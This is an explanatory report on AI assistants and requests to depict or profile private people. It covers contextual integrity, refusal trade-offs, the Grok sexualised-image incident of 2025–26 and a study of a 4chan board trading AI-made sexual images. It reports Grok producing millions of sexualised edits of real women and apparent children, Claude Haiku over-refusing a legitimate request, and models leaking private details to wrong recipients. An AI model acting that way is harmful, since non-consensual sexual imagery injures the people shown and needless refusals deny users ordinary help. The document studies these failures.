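# How AI assistants should handle requests to depict or profile private individuals

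## Requests about private people and why they are hard to judge

AI assistants are general-purpose AI models that companies offer to the public as chatbots, image and video tools, or agents, which take several steps on their own, such as searching the web and combining what they find. People often ask assistants for things that involve somebody else, such as a picture of a person they know, a message written in that person's name, or information about where the person works and lives. Most of these requests are ordinary, but some are part of a personal vendetta, and the wording often doesn't show which ones.

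The request "find out where this person lives" might come from a process server, who delivers court papers to people named in a lawsuit. It might also come from someone who is planning a family reunion and has lost touch with a cousin, or from a former partner whom a court has ordered to stay away from the person.

American law already treats these users differently. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994, in the United States Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, generally forbids state motor vehicle departments to release drivers' personal information. Its list of permitted uses includes delivering court papers but not a reunion. For a request like the cousin's, a department may mail a copy to the person concerned, who can agree to the release or ignore the letter. California's standard order for domestic violence cases, the Judicial Council of California's *Temporary Restraining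 Order* (2024), bars the restrained person, here the former partner, from any action to find the protected person's address. The statute behind it, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*, requires judges to include that ban unless they have good cause to leave it out. A sensible assistant would help the process server, offer the cousin a way to pass on a message, and refuse the former partner, but all three send it the same six words.

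### Private individuals and public figures

A private individual is someone who, unlike a public figure, has no public role that would make their life a matter of general interest. Many people fall somewhere in between, and courts and platforms draw the line in different places.

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a lawyer sued a magazine that had falsely accused him of framing a policeman. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he was neither a public official nor a public figure, although he had once served on city committees. It reasoned that private people should get stronger protection because they have fewer effective ways to answer a falsehood and have not chosen the exposure. The Court added that unless someone is generally famous, whether they count as a public figure depends on their role in the particular controversy. Someone can therefore be a public figure on one subject and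 a private person on every other.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines public figures in its *Bullying and Harassment* policy as state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with over one million followers, and people who receive substantial news coverage. The company's earlier rule, in Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2021), set the threshold at 100,000 followers and included anyone who held a government position through a political process. A town councillor was therefore a public figure under the old rule but is not under the new one, unless they receive substantial news coverage. An influencer with 10,000 followers falls below both thresholds, even though those followers may reasonably want to know who pays for the influencer's recommendations. Meta also has a middle category, the "limited scope" public figure, for people briefly in the news,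 including those who became famous against their will. They get more protection than celebrities and less than private adults.

Knowing whether someone is a public or private figure is not enough to judge a request, because public figures have private information too. Meta's policy protects everyone, including celebrities, from threats to publish their home address. Where a councillor's children go to school is not public business, even though the councillor's votes are. An assistant therefore has to consider which fact or image the user wants as well as whom it concerns.

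### Depicting and profiling

To depict someone is to produce a picture, video, voice recording or text that shows them doing or saying something. Most depictions use a likeness (a person's recognisable face, body or voice). They range from a retouched wedding photograph to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent, whether with a camera or with AI. Nudification uses AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image. A fabricated screenshot is a generated image of a message, post or document that the named person never wrote. It harms that person when people believe it, while a sexual image can humiliate its target even when every viewer knows it is fake.

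Profiling means gathering or inferring facts about a person. It produces a dossier, a profile of one person assembled from scattered sources. Doxxing is revealing a person's address, identity or other private details without consent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, sort the facts in a dossier by the work needed to get them. Some, such as an email address, turn up in a plain search. A language model can infer others from the context of a single text. The rest emerge only when an agent combines several sources, and these are the hardest to govern with rules about individual facts. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, retells an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder. A guest then arrives and tells everyone that he was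 the priest's first confessor. The two remarks together reveal that the guest confessed to murder, though neither does so by itself.

When a profile of a person is wrong, it becomes hard to distinguish from a depiction. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report by the developers of an open model, tests whether the model would accept a question's premise about a lawsuit that never happened, or produce a partly correct biography of an identifiable private person. The model refused most of the biography requests, though refusal rates varied widely by name and language. It rejected the invented lawsuit almost every time, except in the one tested language with little training text available.

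### What the assistant cannot confirm

The identity-verification problem is that an assistant usually cannot confirm who the target is, who is asking, or whether the target has agreed.

A name may belong to hundreds of people, a photograph does not establish a person's age, and neither shows the person's legal situation. For example, a chatbot that has just received a woman's name cannot check a state database for a restraining order, as a Californian police officer can.

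All three users in the opening example can say they are process servers. Companies that sell access to personal records try to deter that lie with penalties. LexisNexis' *DPPA Permissible Uses* page states that subscribers must select a lawful purpose before they search driver records, and warns that they can lose their account and be referred to the authorities for a false selection. Someone who types a false occupation into a chatbot seldom runs a comparable risk. An honest claim may not help the user either. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models, of the kind an organisation runs on its own computers, refused more often when the prompt invoked legal authority. This would make it harder for a real process server to get help, and would not stop a user who claims no authority. Even a true claim may not settle the question, because the California order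 lets the restrained person send legal papers through a process server, so the process server could be working for the former partner.

The target's agreement is even harder to judge, because the target is not in the conversation. A user may say that a friend is happy to appear in a picture, but the friend may have had a different picture in mind. In some cases agreement is not enough. Under the California order, contact remains forbidden even if the protected person invites it, and only a court can change that.

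### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) sets out the most widely used theory for sorting such cases, which is that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. The theory has no presumption in favour of secrecy. It is appropriate for a patient to share a diagnosis with a doctor, or for a landlord to receive a tenant's financial record, but not for the diagnosis to reach an employer.

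Five parameters describe a flow of information. The sender passes the information on, the recipient gets it, and the subject is the person it concerns. The type of information might be a symptom, a salary or an address. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves. Consent is one such condition, and others include confidentiality, a legal requirement and payment.

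| Parameter | Process server | Cousin | Former partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Assistant, using records and web pages | Assistant, using records and web pages | Assistant, using records and web pages |
| Recipient | Someone delivering court papers | A relative | Someone under a no-contact order |
| Subject | A party to a lawsuit | A relative who has lost touch | A protected person |
| Type of information | Current home address | Current home address | Current home address |
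| Transmission principle | A court case requires notice | With the subject's agreement | A court has forbidden it |
| Fitting response | Help | Offer to relay a message | Refuse |

The subject's row changes even though she may be the same woman throughout, because Nissenbaum describes people by the role in which they act. According to *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), changing any one parameter creates a different flow, so whether it is justified has to be considered again. The user's request gives a subject and a type of information but leaves out the recipient's role and the transmission principle. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that an analysis with any parameter missing is inconclusive. On that view, the request alone has no right answer, and an assistant can use the theory to identify the missing information but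 not to obtain it.

The theory is more immediately useful against the argument that an address is public anyway. Putting a courthouse's paper records online changes who can receive them and on what terms, so it creates a new flow of information that needs its own justification. There is some evidence that such changes matter in practice. After Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, stopped letting people search its property database by owner's name, *I know where you live* (2011) reported a user study in which some participants could no longer find a given person's address, though others found it by other means. An agent that searches on a user's behalf supplies the skill that the unsuccessful participants lacked.

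None of the five parameters covers what the recipient will do with the information, which matters directly in the case of the former partner. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding "use" as a sixth parameter, and Nissenbaum was coming to agree by 2019. It seems hard to judge a request for a home address without considering use. Prosecutors have brought stalking cases in which the accused used a chatbot, and the danger in such cases lies in what the user does after getting the answer.

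*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) turns the theory into a simulation. One language model played a person with private information, such as a home address, and another tried to obtain it. In one set of conversations, a delivery team needed a buyer's address, so sharing it was right. In another, the delivery was real but the person asking worked in marketing, so sharing it was wrong. Neither always withholding nor always sharing gives the right result in both sets. All four models tested shared with the rightful recipient every time, but they all also disclosed information to wrong recipients when the need was genuine. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the characters gave away their own details rather than a third person's, so the failure rates do not apply to today's assistants. The opening request could lead an assistant to the same mistake,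 because a real lawsuit makes it seem that anyone who mentions it should get the address.

### Ordinary uses and the two errors

Refusing every request about a private person would be the simplest policy, but it would block many everyday requests. A sample safety policy in *Compliance2LoRA* (2026), a paper on fitting models to different sets of rules, applies a blanket refusal only to addresses. Under that policy, the AI must refuse "Find the address of [person]", whoever asks.

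Users restore damaged family photographs or add an absent uncle to a wedding picture. Families prepare portraits and short films for funerals, when the person shown can no longer consent. Genealogists look for living cousins as well as dead ancestors. Someone about to meet a stranger from a dating site checks that the name, job and photographs match, and a tenant checks that the person asking for a deposit owns the flat. Reporters need to find witnesses. Cuillier (2022), in *Misguided Exemptions*, argues that laws closing off home addresses in public records deprive small newsrooms and freelancers of that information, while anyone who can afford $24.86 a month can buy the same data commercially. Cuillier adds that there is little evidence on how often criminals use public records to find people.

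Victims of abuse perhaps have the most to lose if an assistant refuses such requests. They have to describe another person in detail, keep that person's messages and set out a history of what happened. California's restraining order form has a space for the applicant to enter the restrained person's address, so a request to find out where someone lives could come from a victim. A judge can also permit the protected person to record communications that break the order.

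An assistant can therefore give a user harmful help, which injures the target, or over-refuse by declining a legitimate request that was safe to answer. Ebead and colleagues encountered over-refusal when Claude Haiku 4.5 would not act out a scene in which a university worker had a valid reason to need a student's bank details for a stipend. The model described the setup as a social engineering attack, meaning an attempt to trick someone into giving up information.

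Wrongly refusing a request harms the user, who notices at once and can complain or go elsewhere, whereas helping with a harmful request harms the target, who may never learn that an assistant was involved. Meta can ask targets to report some kinds of abuse themselves because they can see the posts. Targets cannot see a user's private conversation with a chatbot, so they have nothing to report until a picture circulates or someone appears at their home.

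When harmful requests are rare, a model that refuses most of them can still turn away far more honest users. Suppose, for illustration, that one address request in 1,000 comes from someone who means harm, and that a model refuses 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 90 dangerous ones, misses 10, and turns away 4,995 honest users, about 55 for every dangerous request stopped. That trade-off may be justified if the refusal keeps a stalker from getting the address, but it is a poor one if the stalker buys the address elsewhere the same day.

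Partial help can reduce the harm of misjudging a request. A motor vehicle department that forwards a letter helps the cousin without exposing anyone, and an assistant can similarly draft a note for relatives to pass along. In a sample reply from *VISTA* (2025), a paper on checking chatbots' answers claim by claim, the assistant declines to look up a friend's email address and suggests going through mutual contacts. Partial help works less well for images, because the picture is usually all the user wants.

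### Where behaviour is set

Developers can apply these judgements in several ways. Training shapes a model's general tendencies through examples and rewards. Written instructions, including the company's rules for the model, specify how it should treat particular kinds of request, while a usage policy sets rules for users. A classifier is a separate model that labels requests or outputs, for instance as ones to block. Product limits determine what the assistant can do, such as whether it accepts uploaded photographs of faces or searches the web for a name. Account enforcement means warning, suspending or banning users.

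Safeguards that work in one setting may fail in another. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared requests to disclose a third party's private information with and without a tool for sending it, and found that models refused less when using the tool, by amounts that varied between models. It is also hard for outsiders to tell which safeguard blocked a request. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biology questions, counts both answers blocked by the provider's filter and refusals written by the model as refusals. A user who gets no answer has similar trouble telling the two apart.

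Account enforcement is the only one of these measures that is normally based on more than a single conversation. Meta's *Restricting accounts of public figures during civil unrest* describes the usual pattern on social media, where the company disables accounts after repeated violations or a very severe one. The equivalent for an assistant is noticing that one account has asked about the same woman every night for a month, when any one of those requests, seen alone, might have come from the cousin.

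## Grok's sexualised edits of real people's photographs, 2025–26

In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence), to undress people in ordinary photographs. Within two weeks, Grok's account had published millions of sexualised images. Requests to alter someone's picture are normally private, but these requests and the resulting images were public, so researchers could count them.

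### How the feature worked

Users on X could reply to a photograph, mention Grok's account and describe a change, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly underneath. New Mexico's lawsuit, quoted in MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026), describes a typical case in which someone posts a photograph of herself or her child, another user replies with a one-line request, and Grok posts a realistic nude picture of the person shown.

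At the end of December 2025, X made this easier by letting users edit any posted image with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the surge in use to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced the feature. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates it to 31 December, when Musk shared Grok pictures of himself in a bikini and of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it.

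One-click editing seems to have started the rise in the number of images Grok posted. Musk's posts probably explain much of the increase that followed, though use of a new feature would have grown for a while anyway. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse and disinformation, put the total from 29 December to 8 January at 4.6 million. If the two counts used the same method, Grok posted between 100,000 and 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December combined, or at most about 100,000 a day, compared with nearly 500,000 a day afterwards.

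### From the first complaints to the restrictions

Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported on 3 January that the chatbot had responded with a post from its own account about "lapses in safeguards" and an urgent fix. The post is weak evidence of a fix, because a language model can write such a statement whether or not engineers have changed anything. TechSpot quoted an X spokesperson who addressed only users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

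X first limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, on 8 January (9 January in some accounts). The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism noted that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* adds that the company blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal.

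The January rules covered Grok's account on X but not the separate Grok app and website, where users could still generate sexual images in private. In October 2026, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, disclosed further restrictions on Grok, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### Two counts and why they differ

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published their estimates on the same day, 22 January 2026.

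| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images Grok posted | More than 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| People included | Women | Women, men and children |
| Sexualised share | At least 41% | 65% (12,995 images) |
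| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |
| Appearing to show children | No estimate | About 23,000 (101 images in the sample) |

The newspaper took its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The newspaper used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. Its reporters call the result a conservative estimate.

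The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a broader definition, counting any photorealistic image that showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. Its figure would therefore include a man in swimming trunks, but the newspaper's would not. The two extra days contributed few images, so most of the gap must come from who and what each organisation counted. TechSpot reported in January a still higher estimate by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who considered 85% of Grok's images sexualised.

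The figure of 3 million comes from a random sample of 20,000 images, so chance would shift it by only about 30,000 either way. Labelling errors could matter more. The tool that sorted the images had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool found. If all its mistakes ran in one direction, the total could be wrong by roughly a tenth, which would still leave at least 2.7 million images.

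The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, which researchers reviewed by hand to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The count doesn't establish that, because its definition includes a child in ordinary swimwear and the researchers took steps to avoid viewing abuse material. Some of the images may well have been illegal, but the sample can't be used to estimate how many.

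### What neither count measures

Neither estimate measures how many people were targeted, because many images may show the same person. Conger and colleagues report that 43,000 videos on Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, depicted 3,800 individuals, an average of about eleven videos each. Without a similar ratio for Grok, nobody can estimate how many women the 1.8 million images depict.

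The share of private individuals is also unknown. The newspaper found that the women included popular influencers, musicians and actresses, as well as others who appeared to be everyday users of X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate identified some public figures, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. Even with a full count, researchers would have to decide whether minor influencers are private individuals.

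The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of roughly 3 million images also doesn't measure consent. The Center did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not separate edits of real photographs from pictures of invented people, or tell whether a woman had asked for the edit herself or whether the original was already sexual. It clearly states these limits, but some later accounts still call all the images non-consensual. Researchers who tried to identify non-consensual images reported much smaller numbers. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, the detection company Copyleaks conservatively estimated about one a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, and another researcher catalogued almost 500 cases. These are lower limits from partial views of X, so they don't refute the larger estimates.

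The totals also leave out everything users made in the app or on the website but never posted. They may overstate the number of non-consensual images on X and understate the total number of sexual images Grok produced.

### The design choices that mattered

Tools for undressing people in photographs existed before Grok, but X had the photographs, the editing tool and the audience in one place. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told The New York Times that no earlier tool had matched Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

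X also had evidence that most assistants lack, because it knew which account had posted a photograph and which account wanted to change it. It could have refused edits by anyone except the poster. That rule would be imperfect, because people also post pictures of their children, friends and former partners, but it would have stopped a stranger from altering a woman's picture underneath her own post. More than 20 American attorneys general asked for something similar. Their demands, listed in the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026), included letting X users control whether Grok can edit their content. Contextual integrity supports this demand, because a woman who shares a holiday photograph has agreed to let people look at it, not to let a stranger have it altered and republished.

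Public posting increased the harm because the edited picture reached the target and her followers, and showed other readers that the request worked. It also exposed the abuse. Women saw the pictures and objected, including one who wrote "Immediately delete this" on 5 January, while researchers could count the images and regulators could examine them. After X restricted the public account but left the app and website open, users could continue in private, so the fall in public images does not show how far the total fell.

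Grok's own account published the images, which may also change who is legally responsible. With an ordinary image tool, the user decides whether to publish the picture. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* points out that regulators used to absolve social networks of responsibility for unlawful material their users posted, but here a chatbot with the same owner as the network helped make the images and published them there.

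Restricting the feature to subscribers reduced the number of edits without checking whether each one was acceptable. A paying user is no more likely than anyone else to have the consent of the person pictured. Payment might deter some people by linking their requests to a bank card, but Virginia's attorney general argues in a lawsuit that it "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

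Blocking by country has a different weakness, because such blocks usually depend on the user's location, while the harm occurs where the target lives and where people know her. If X's block worked that way, a user in a country without a relevant law could still have altered a photograph of a woman in a country that has one.

The rule about revealing clothing addressed the problem more directly, but it depended on the garment. A week after X announced it, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The rule also blocks some harmless requests, such as a woman's request to edit her own beach photograph. The company may have based the rule on clothing because a model can recognise clothing more easily than consent.

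Grok's written instructions may also have contributed. According to Virginia's lawsuit, they included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Assuming good intent is sensible for many requests about other people, since most users are honest, but not for sexual edits, because even a well-meaning user needs the agreement of the person pictured and the model cannot check whether the user has it.

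xAI had few people who could catch these problems. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, that suggest Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

### Later tests of Grok

Grok's app and website were still producing sexual content when The New York Times published its count. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cited reports that the app still undressed real people after the 14 January restrictions. The new rules therefore changed what one account would post but left the same abilities available elsewhere.

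In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit generated content was still available on Grok's platform. This is evidence about moderation more than refusals, because a company can stop generating such images and still fail to remove old ones.

Two reports from September emphasise different parts of the same findings by The New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) says that Grok continued to generate banned content. The Hungarian report *Bármit is mond Elon Musk* (PCWPlus) says that X had tightened its restrictions on Grok but still could not control what its users post. Both can be true if Grok refused more often than in January but not always.

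The News International, citing Reuters, reported in October that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. This failure is more telling than most because the users supplied the one fact that an assistant usually lacks, so the difficulty of verifying identity does not excuse it. But the article does not identify the tester, the date or the number of attempts, so it shows that the failure happened but not how common it was.

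Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom's researchers planned to run tests in February and March 2026 using accounts and devices under Ofcom's control. This would let them repeat the same request under known conditions, which is hard to do with screenshots from the public.

### How xAI answered

The company's tone changed over the year. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk first laughed at the altered images and praised X's user growth. By mid-January, X was declaring "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. In November, after two states sued, the company said that people who tried to make sexual images of minors had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It added that it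 had promptly tightened its protections, which should block any request for explicit images of minors or real people.

Attempts to get round the limits do not explain most of the images from early January, though some users surely did try, and Virginia says in its lawsuit that people openly traded methods for doing so. X announced its ban on revealing clothing only on 14 January, after both counts had ended, so a user who asked for a bikini before then had no such rule to evade. The company's statement also concerns "explicit" images, while the counts cover a much wider class of sexualised ones. Its claim could therefore be accurate without answering the complaint of a woman whose photograph Grok had edited to show her in a bikini.

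xAI also reports suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such tips in the United States. Harrison Dupré writes that, according to the center, more than 90% of xAI's reports were unusable because they lacked key information. Some reports have led somewhere: Masnick and Bode note that police have arrested several people for using Grok to produce abuse material, in some cases after reports from X.

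In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users. It alleges that he broke the terms of service by turning non-sexual photographs into sexually explicit ones (Maruf, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, discusses this case alongside the suits that seek to hold xAI itself responsible. A court could find both the user and xAI at fault, since a user's guilt does not settle whether the company should have built the tool differently.

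### Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

Within days, Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and countries including France, India, Australia and Brazil opened inquiries. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* accused the company of facilitating or aiding the creation of sexual images of people without their consent, and demanded immediate action.

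In Britain, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. It welcomed the new restrictions three days later but kept the case open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists questions including whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected children. On 14 October, Ofcom moved on to deciding whether X had broken its duties. It narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints, because X had fixed a fault that let some users reach pornography without an age check.

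The European Commission's inquiry had also produced no outcome by 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle wrote about it. EU law requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, it could fine X up to 6% of X's annual revenue.

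American cities and states have mostly used consumer protection law. Baltimore sued in March (Stempel, 2026, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’*), and Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November. Virginia says the companies misled the public in January about their new limits, because users could still make the images in the app and on the website. Both states' complaints rely heavily on journalists' investigations, so they add legal claims more than independent evidence about how Grok behaved.

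New Mexico joined the attorneys general's letter in January, then sued xAI and Musk personally on 1 December. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports that the state alleges Grok made dozens of sexualised images of adults and children in New Mexico without their knowledge or consent. The state also alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the company.

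Three teenage victims in Tennessee also sued. They allege that abusers used school yearbook and homecoming photographs to make sexual images of one of them. In September, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reported a survivor's claim that Grok had used pictures of her abuse to generate new ones. Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors that Grok had produced.

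In their lawsuits, Virginia seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each wilful violation and New Mexico seeks $5,000. The total will depend more on what counts as a violation than on either rate. If a New Mexico court found 50 unlawful images and counted each as one violation, the penalty would be $250,000, a trivial sum for Musk's companies. If it counted every misleading statement to every user in the state, the total could be thousands of times larger. Both states also want the courts to make the companies give up profits from the alleged violations and to forbid them from repeating the conduct.

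## A forum where users order sexual images of people they know

Grok published its edits underneath the original photographs, where the women in them could often see them. On 4chan, an anonymous image forum, users order similar pictures from one another, and the person shown is unlikely to find them. On its Adult Requests board, a user posts an ordinary photograph of someone, often describing the sexual image they want. Another user who has the software to make it may reply with a picture or video. The posts disappear within days.

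For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected archived threads from this board covering 27 January to 8 March 2026. The 3,661 threads contained 49,874 images and videos. The researchers identified 24,105 of these as AI-generated sexual material depicting real people, and classified 55.8% of that material as showing non-celebrities. Their abstract gives the figure in earlier studies as 4.7%.

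Sixty-one named accounts each posted at least five items and together produced about a fifth of the material, including 780 items from one account. Some of these suppliers asked requesters for the target's name and how they knew her, which links the picture to her identity.

### How the researchers identified the material

The researchers first filtered out nonsexual images. A commercial detector then labelled 13,539 of the remaining images as AI-generated. Because that detector tends to miss photographs where only the clothing has changed, the researchers trained their own detector for those, and it found another 2,363. They had only 206 images to build it with. It made no mistakes on the 42 they set aside for testing, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

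For videos, they checked a random sample of 200, found that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content, and so counted all 8,203 videos they had processed. This shortcut probably inflated the total only slightly. Even if 5% of the videos were something else, the total would fall by only about 400.

A more serious weakness is that no step checks whether the person shown is real. A picture of an invented woman would pass every filter and count as a non-celebrity, because nobody would recognise her. Most targets are presumably real, since people use the board to post photographs of others, but the study cannot show how many.

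The 55.8% is also a share of files, not people. The researchers identified 2,700 celebrities, who appear in an average of about four files each. They give no equivalent number for non-celebrities, but argue that these people typically appear in only a few files. If their average is below four, private individuals make up an even larger share of the people targeted.

### Comparing the board with earlier sites

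Cui and colleagues do not say where the 4.7% comes from. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, studied what was then the largest site for sexual deepfake videos and report a higher figure. Of the 1,942 people they looked up, 271 (14%) fell far below the site's own threshold for a celebrity. Women made up 95.3% of the 1,942, which leaves 4.7%, so the figure in the abstract may come from a misreading of that result.

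Even the 14% is a poor baseline, because MrDeepFakes officially allowed only celebrities, such as people with more than 100,000 followers on Instagram. Han and colleagues also looked up only the people who appeared most often, which would leave out a private person who appeared in a single video. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which Cui and colleagues also use for comparison, searched for image models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". Neither study could have found many private individuals. To show that users' choice of targets has shifted, researchers would need to apply the same method to the same board in different years.

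Better support for the claim that most targets on the board are private individuals comes from the text of posts, which can be assessed without face recognition software. For *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read 1,000 opening posts from the same board, dating from November 2024 to September 2025, and classified 86.1% as requests for synthetic sexual images. Most of the requests seemed to concern private people, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

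### Telling private people from celebrities

Cui and colleagues defined celebrities broadly, including influencers with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. In a single pass, Google's Gemini model too often misidentified ordinary people as celebrities, so they switched to two passes. In the first, they gave the model only the face and had it name the person if it was confident. In the second, they gave it the whole picture and had it check the first answer, partly by judging whether the photograph looked professional.

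The two passes correctly classified 88 of 100 images that the researchers had labelled by hand. A classifier trained on a fixed list of celebrities got 68% right. The 12% error rate could affect the main finding. If every mistake were a celebrity whom the model failed to recognise, the true share of non-celebrities would be about 44%, no longer a majority. Mistakes in the other direction would cancel some of these out, but the researchers do not report how many of each kind they found.

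An assistant would face the same difficulty if its rules gave private people more protection than public figures. A stronger model would recognise more faces, but it would still need a definition of a public figure. An influencer with 50,000 followers is a celebrity under Cui and colleagues' definition but not under MrDeepFakes' rule or Meta's follower threshold. Han and colleagues found more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters who had little or no social media following. A model might recognise none of these women, even though they appear on television. It could also make the opposite mistake, since a professional wedding portrait can make a private person look famous.

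An assistant with such a rule should therefore treat anyone whose face it does not recognise as a private individual. As a result, it may refuse legitimate requests about minor public figures, such as a caricature of a small town's mayor. For sexual images, an assistant doesn't need to tell a classmate from an actress if it refuses to sexualise any real person without consent.

### Whether an assistant's refusal makes a difference

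Most of the material on the board came from open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computer without the developer's filters. The commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan. The researchers left altered photographs out of this analysis, but even if none of those came from these models, the models account for more than half of all the files.

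Assistants' small part in the board's output may partly be a result of their refusals, because someone who can get a sexual image from an assistant has no reason to ask strangers for one. The board is therefore a misleading sample for judging how much refusals achieve when users can turn to an open model.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro provide the best evidence that users move elsewhere. On 28 April 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images. MrDeepFakes closed a week later, after a service provider cut it off. They compared the deepfake section on each of three other sites with that site's other pornographic sections, weighted to match the deepfake section's earlier activity. 4chan's deepfake section received about 3,300 more posts a week than this comparison predicted, and those on the other two sites also grew.

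The timing leaves some doubt about the cause, because on one site the rise began in mid-March, before either event. AI tools also improved during the year, which would have increased activity in deepfake sections but not in the others. Enforcement had barely begun. Platforms did not have to remove reported images under the Act until May 2026, and Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that US authorities seized two sites' domain names under the Act that June.

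More importantly, the study tested the effect of a website closing with a law on its way, not the effect of an assistant refusing. People who already use deepfake forums are likely to look for another one if theirs closes, but someone who asks an assistant on impulse may give up when it refuses.

The board provides evidence that effort matters. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests over 41 days from people who asked a stranger instead of making the image themselves. They could match only 22.6% of these requests to a reply. The true rate is probably higher, because the face-matching software misses unclear faces and does not cover private messages. Still, many requesters seem to have received nothing. An assistant without safeguards could answer almost all of them immediately.

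A mainstream product can also produce far more than the board. The board averaged about 590 items a day. By the lower of the two main estimates, Grok posted at least 200,000 sexualised images of women a day in early January. Many of these were much milder, and some may have shown invented people. But if only 1% were comparable to those on the board, Grok was still producing more than three times as many as the board.

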